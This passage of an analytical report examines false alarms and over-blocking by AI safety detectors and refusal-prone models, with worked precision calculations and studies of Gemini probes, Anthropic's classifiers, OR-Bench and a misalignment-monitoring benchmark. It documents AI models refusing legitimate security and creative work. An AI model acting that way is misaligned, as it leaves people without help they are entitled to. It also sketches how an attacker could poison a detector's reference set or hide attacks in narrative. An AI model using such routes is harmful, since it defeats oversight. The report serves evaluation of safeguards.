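The paper's remedy, Label-Trim, is to have someone label only the highest-scoring calibration examples and remove the outliers among them. The false positive guarantee still approximately holds if the number of labels is at most $\alpha(n+1)$, which is ten in this example, and the set contains many harmless prompts. Labeling ten examples takes little work, but the labeler has to distinguish dark fiction from attacks, since the highest scores will include both. Removing the fiction would lower the threshold and bring back the false alarms.

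Label-Trim can't find harmful prompts whose scores are ordinary, and it cleans only the data used to set the threshold, not the reference examples from which the detector measures distance. With a nearest-neighbour score and $k=50$, fifty similar attacks that go undetected and enter the reference set are enough to make the next one look normal. A patient attacker could send them on purpose. Piet and colleagues did not test this, since they assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor adapt to it.

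### Users who disappear from the data

Blocking distorts the data in the opposite direction. Suppose a service resets its threshold every week to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but calibrates it only on prompts that passed the previous threshold. The original threshold passes 99% of harmless prompts. The next one blocks 1% of those, leaving 98.01%. After 52 resets, only $0.99^{53}$, or about 59%, of the original range of harmless prompts still gets through.

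The highest-scoring prompts are blocked first, so writers of dark fiction would be among the first to lose access. If blocked users leave, the measured false positive rate will stay at about 1% every week and won't reveal their departure. The experiment by Piet and colleagues could not show this effect because its prompts came from existing logs, so nobody could leave after a false alarm.

To prevent this, the service can send a random sample of flagged prompts to human reviewers and return the harmless ones to the calibration data. If reviewers see one flagged prompt in ten, each harmless prompt they find should count ten times, to stand in for the nine that nobody checked.

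## The trade-off between detection and over-blocking

Anyone who blocks flagged prompts, or pays people to review them, needs to know how many flags will be false alarms. Harmful prompts are rare in most traffic, so most of the prompts that even a good detector flags are harmless.

### A million prompts

Take a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful prompts and flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones. That makes 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, for a precision of

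$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%.$$

About eleven of every twelve flagged prompts are harmless. Catching all 1,000 harmful prompts would raise precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%.

The calculation assumes that the 1% rate applies to every kind of harmless prompt. If 5% of the harmless prompts are creative and the detector flags 41% of those, as in the earlier invented example, it raises about 20,480 false alarms on creative prompts and 9,490 on everything else. The total of about 30,000 false alarms lowers precision to 3.1%.

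The average false positive rate is now 3%, but the errors fall mostly on creative users, who send 5% of the harmless prompts and get 68% of the false alarms. If flags are independent, a creative user who sends five harmless prompts has a 7% chance of getting all of them through, compared with 95% for other users.

Real refusals can be just as concentrated in certain tasks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet 12.2% of the exchanges ended in an outright refusal. The rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a prompt contained attackers' vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload". These refusals came from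 language models rather than separate detectors, and the requests concerned security rather than fiction. Even so, the 12.2% average would be a poor estimate of the refusal rate for either malware analysis or log reading.

### Putting a price on each error

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Write $c_F$ for the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ for the cost of a missed harmful prompt. With $\pi$, $p_h$ and $p_s$ as before, flagging a prompt $x$ lowers the expected cost when

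$$\frac{p_h(x)}{p_s(x)}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}.$$

If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the first factor on the right is 999. A service that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag any prompt that is more common among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. If it considers a miss 100 times as bad, it should flag only prompts that are at least about ten times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones.

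The next table applies this rule to the invented score distributions behind the 41% figure. It sets the thresholds as though all harmless traffic resembled the reference prompts.

| One miss is as bad as | Threshold | Reference prompts flagged | Creative prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 2.27 | 1.2% | 43% | 77% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 1.50 | 6.7% | 63% | 93% |
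| 10,000 false alarms | 0.73 | 23% | 80% | 99% |

The harm from missed detections and the harm from over-blocking are both hard to estimate. A single harmful answer may do no damage or a great deal, and a user who gives up after a harmless request is refused often leaves no record of how the refusal affected them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind that look for requests for help with cyber-attacks. The researchers choose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. They justify this ratio by the rarity of attacks, and consider an occasional false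 alarm on a security question acceptable.

The weights apply to rates, so how much each error counts per prompt depends on the traffic. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are attacks. In a million prompts, ten percentage points of missed attacks is then 100 prompts, and one point of false alarms is about 10,000. The weights treat these as equal, so one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms. The weight of 2 is also less harsh than it looks, because it makes every false alarm count equally if there is one harmless security question for every 25 ordinary prompts.

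A bigger problem for security users is that the researchers apparently set the threshold without using any harmless security questions. According to the paper's list of data sets, the validation data contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but none of these questions. The weight of 2 could therefore affect how the researchers compared finished probes, but not where they put the threshold.

### Refusals across models

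Language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 32 models, using harmless prompts that sound risky. The models' own training causes these refusals, so they are not a detector's false positives, but in both cases the user gets no answer to a harmless request.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, first wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each request into five milder ones that should be harmless but still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each new prompt was safe. A prompt that failed the vote could still qualify if a model without safety moderation gave it an answer that the voting models considered safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of them, which at least three leading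 models had refused, form a hard subset. Another 600 prompts are harmful and are used to detect models that answer everything.

Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 57.4% in the first version tested to 12.7% in the last, but that last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems.

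Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. That would be up to 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. The hard subset consists of the prompts that several models refused, and a careful model might be right to refuse some of them.

The trade-off is also weaker than the correlation suggests. One GPT-4 version refused 12.1% of the hard harmless prompts, about as few as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the GPT-4 models were much safer. The same instruction also affected models very differently. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

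OR-Bench, on which Ganguly and colleagues tested T3, does little to measure over-blocking of creative requests. When Mixtral rewrote harmful requests for the benchmark, it at first kept turning them into fiction, such as stealing a car in a movie, so the benchmark's developers told it not to use fictional framing.

More recently, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven collections, half harmful and half harmless. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B made the opposite mistake, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 54% of the harmful ones. Gemma 2 9B missed about as few harmful items as Llama but flagged only 27% of the harmless ones, so most of Llama's false alarms did not improve detection.

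### Extra alarms for unforeseen failures

The best argument for accepting more false alarms is that a more sensitive detector might catch a danger nobody has trained a classifier to recognise. Feng and colleagues test this with their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), which contains whole conversations, including the model's replies. Seven kinds of failure are missing from the training data: jailbreaks, insecure code, two kinds of deception about software tools, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user.

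The combined monitor adds a guard model's score to a score for unfamiliarity:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

The researchers used the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and again set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar safe conversations, they machine-translated 500 of the safe test conversations into Swahili. The table shows the results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B.

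| Monitor | Average detection, all eight unsafe sets | Average detection, seven unforeseen kinds | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 39% to 45%. Their average includes the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, so detection of unforeseen failures alone was lower than both figures, though it rose by about as much. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, where detection rose from 46.3% to 70.0% with both detectors, and scheming, where it rose from 37.1% to 51.4%. Detection of insecure code and both kinds of tool deception stayed below 3%.

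The Swahili result confirms the earlier worry about a recipe in an unfamiliar language. The monitor passes 99% of these conversations when they are in English, so the change of language caused nearly all of the false alarms.

Feng and colleagues accept these false alarms because they think catching a catastrophic failure may justify them, and because developers can remove them once they are found. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average detection stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can have a large effect because they add variance in the directions that distinguish Swahili from English.

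Adding both detectors to a small guard model was not a reliable substitute for using a larger one. Among monitors built on Qwen 2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard alone (36.7% against 36.0%). Among those built on Gemma 2, the smallest guard with both detectors reached only 34.8%, while the largest guard alone reached 40.4%.

More varied training data improved the detection of only some kinds of failure. For each kind, the researchers trained one guard model on the other six kinds together. They compared it with the combined detections of six guard models, each trained on one of those kinds. With the smallest Gemma model, training on all six together raised detection of scheming from 36% to 70% but lowered detection of extreme flattery from 50% to 43%.

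Lowering the guard model's threshold is simpler than adding the extra detectors and detects almost as much. At a 2% false positive rate on familiar conversations, the guard alone detected 44.1% on average, compared with 45.7% for the guard with both detectors at a 1% rate (44.8% in the paper's separate comparison of thresholds). The lower threshold adds one percentage point of false alarms on familiar conversations, whereas the detectors flag almost everything in Swahili. If the guard alone still flags hardly any Swahili at the lower threshold, it produces fewer false alarms overall than the guard with detectors once about 1% of harmless traffic is as unfamiliar as Swahili.

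The detectors do add information, though. When both monitors had a 2% false positive rate on familiar conversations, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average detection from 44.1% to 56.3%.

Removing the false alarms afterwards may also be harder than the Swahili test suggests. Someone has to notice which kind of conversation is missing, and even after the correction the false-positive rate was more than seven times the intended 1%. Swahili is an easy case because translation doesn't change the meaning. Adding 20 murder scenes to the reference set could let disguised harmful requests through, a risk that MOOD doesn't test.

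### What happens after a flag

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the service handles flagged prompts. If it blocks them, a harmless user gets no answer. If it only logs them, that user notices nothing, but the service still answers harmful requests, and someone has to read the log. The first example produced 10,940 flags per million prompts. A reviewer who reads 200 a day would need 55 days to get through them.

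Human reviewers help most when the service can choose the right cases for them. Hu sent reviewers the half of the items that each model was least confident about, and the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. No large chat service could have people read half of its traffic, but a second automated check can do much of this work.

Suppose a slower and more accurate classifier reads only the flagged prompts, clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. The two stages together then have

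$$\text{FPR}=0.01\times0.10=0.1\%,\qquad \text{TPR}=0.95\times0.95\approx90\%.$$

The service's detection rate falls by about five points, but false alarms fall tenfold, and the slow classifier has to read only 1.1% of the traffic. The table extends this comparison to the service with creative users.

| Harmless traffic | Second stage | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
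| 1% flagged throughout | none | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 1% flagged throughout | clears 90% of false alarms | 999 | 903 | 47% |
| 5% creative, 41% of it flagged | none | 29,970 | 950 | 3.1% |
| 5% creative, 41% of it flagged | clears 90% of false alarms | 2,997 | 903 | 23% |
| 5% creative, 41% of it flagged | clears 90%, but only 50% on creative prompts | 11,189 | 903 | 7.5% |

A second stage helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. In the last row, the second classifier shares some of the first one's difficulty with fiction. It still cuts the false positive rate for creative prompts from 41% to about 20%, but that is too high for people who write fiction.

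A second stage also lets the builder loosen the first threshold, because a flagged prompt is no longer refused automatically. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless prompts and 99% of harmful ones, adding the same second stage gives an overall false positive rate of 0.5% and an overall detection rate of 94%. The slow classifier then processes about 5% of the traffic.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

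Kramár and colleagues measured how their probes and several language models handle different kinds of harmless and harmful prompts. They gave the language models only an instruction to classify the prompt. The first row shows the probe they selected for further tests, and the last row shows a probe that uses a simple linear score with a moving average over tokens.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in a narrative missed |
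|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| Linear probe | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 14.2% |

The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions, almost ten times the rate for ordinary coding prompts. Security experts chose these questions because they resemble attacks, so that figure overstates the rate for security questions in general. The percentages in the conversation column are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

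The last column matters most for fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten plain attacks as narratives containing the attack, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of them. The linear probe missed far fewer but flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The test included no harmless narratives, so it is unclear how many legitimate stories a probe would have to flag to catch the harmful ones.

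Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and the language model decides the cases in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A setting with about one fiftieth of Flash's cost also had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The error bars are wide, and the weighted error doesn't show how many false alarms the second stage removed. Unlike in the worked example, the language model never reviews prompts with very high probe scores, which could hurt novelists whose prompts score that high.

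Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the false positive rates come from test sets, not from live traffic.

### Anthropic's second stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from real traffic. The system it describes guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage, the SWiM probe, runs throughout the exchange. When the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

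This system ran in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false positive rate, because some of the refusals were presumably correct. If harmful queries are rare, the average false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%. But if 0.5% of all queries were legitimate questions about dangerous biology or chemistry, and all the refusals were of these questions, one in ten of them would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

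The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives 0.38% as the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or 19 more refusals. The researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the improvement didn't come from the probe or the second stage. A two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system.

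The final system's clearer advantages are its lower computing requirements and better security. It needed 3.5% of the older design's computing power, and about 198,000 attempts to break it revealed one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. It also improved detection while refusing fewer queries, at least compared with that design.

One reason may be that the two stages make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This comparison used attacks, so it doesn't show whether the second stage would correct the probe's mistakes on harmless stories.

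### Over-blocking on purpose

Anthropic chose a much more cautious setting for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it harder for a disguised harmful request to slip through, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists offensive cybersecurity and the life sciences among the blocked areas and warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers the checks.

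Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that sends flagged requests to Opus 5, a capable model with weaker biology skills, so the user usually still gets an answer. This lowers $c_F$ in the cost formula, which justifies a lower threshold and more false alarms. However, $c_F$ stays above zero because a biologist may have chosen Fable 5 for its stronger biology skills.

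Public figures on these false alarms are scarce. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a press report from June 2026, quotes the company as saying the safeguards trigger in "less than five percent of sessions". That figure includes correct flags and counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had ten requests and each request had an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, 4.9% of sessions would have at least one flag. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries in the weapons system, which also covers fewer subjects.

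According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

A benchmark result gives some idea of how much work safeguards keep a model from finishing. Kelly (2026), in a post for the software vendor Waxell, relays Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards. The same model, under the name Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9% with the safeguards that Anthropic uses for trusted customers. If the difference in safeguards explains the whole gap, the public safeguards kept the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

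Better information about the user could reduce false alarms without raising the detection threshold. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company considers account trust signals. These signals supply some of the context that a prompt's text lacks, although new users may have little history to show that they can be trusted.

Other evidence from deployed models is anecdotal. According to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The same article reports that OpenAI's managers were reluctant to refuse many biology questions because health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

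For creative writing, the only evidence of over-blocking is user complaints. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collects user reports that an August update to Google's Gemini app blocked harmless stories, role-play and a question about converting a document to Markdown. These complaints can't establish how often harmless requests are blocked, or whether a separate filter or the model itself blocked them.
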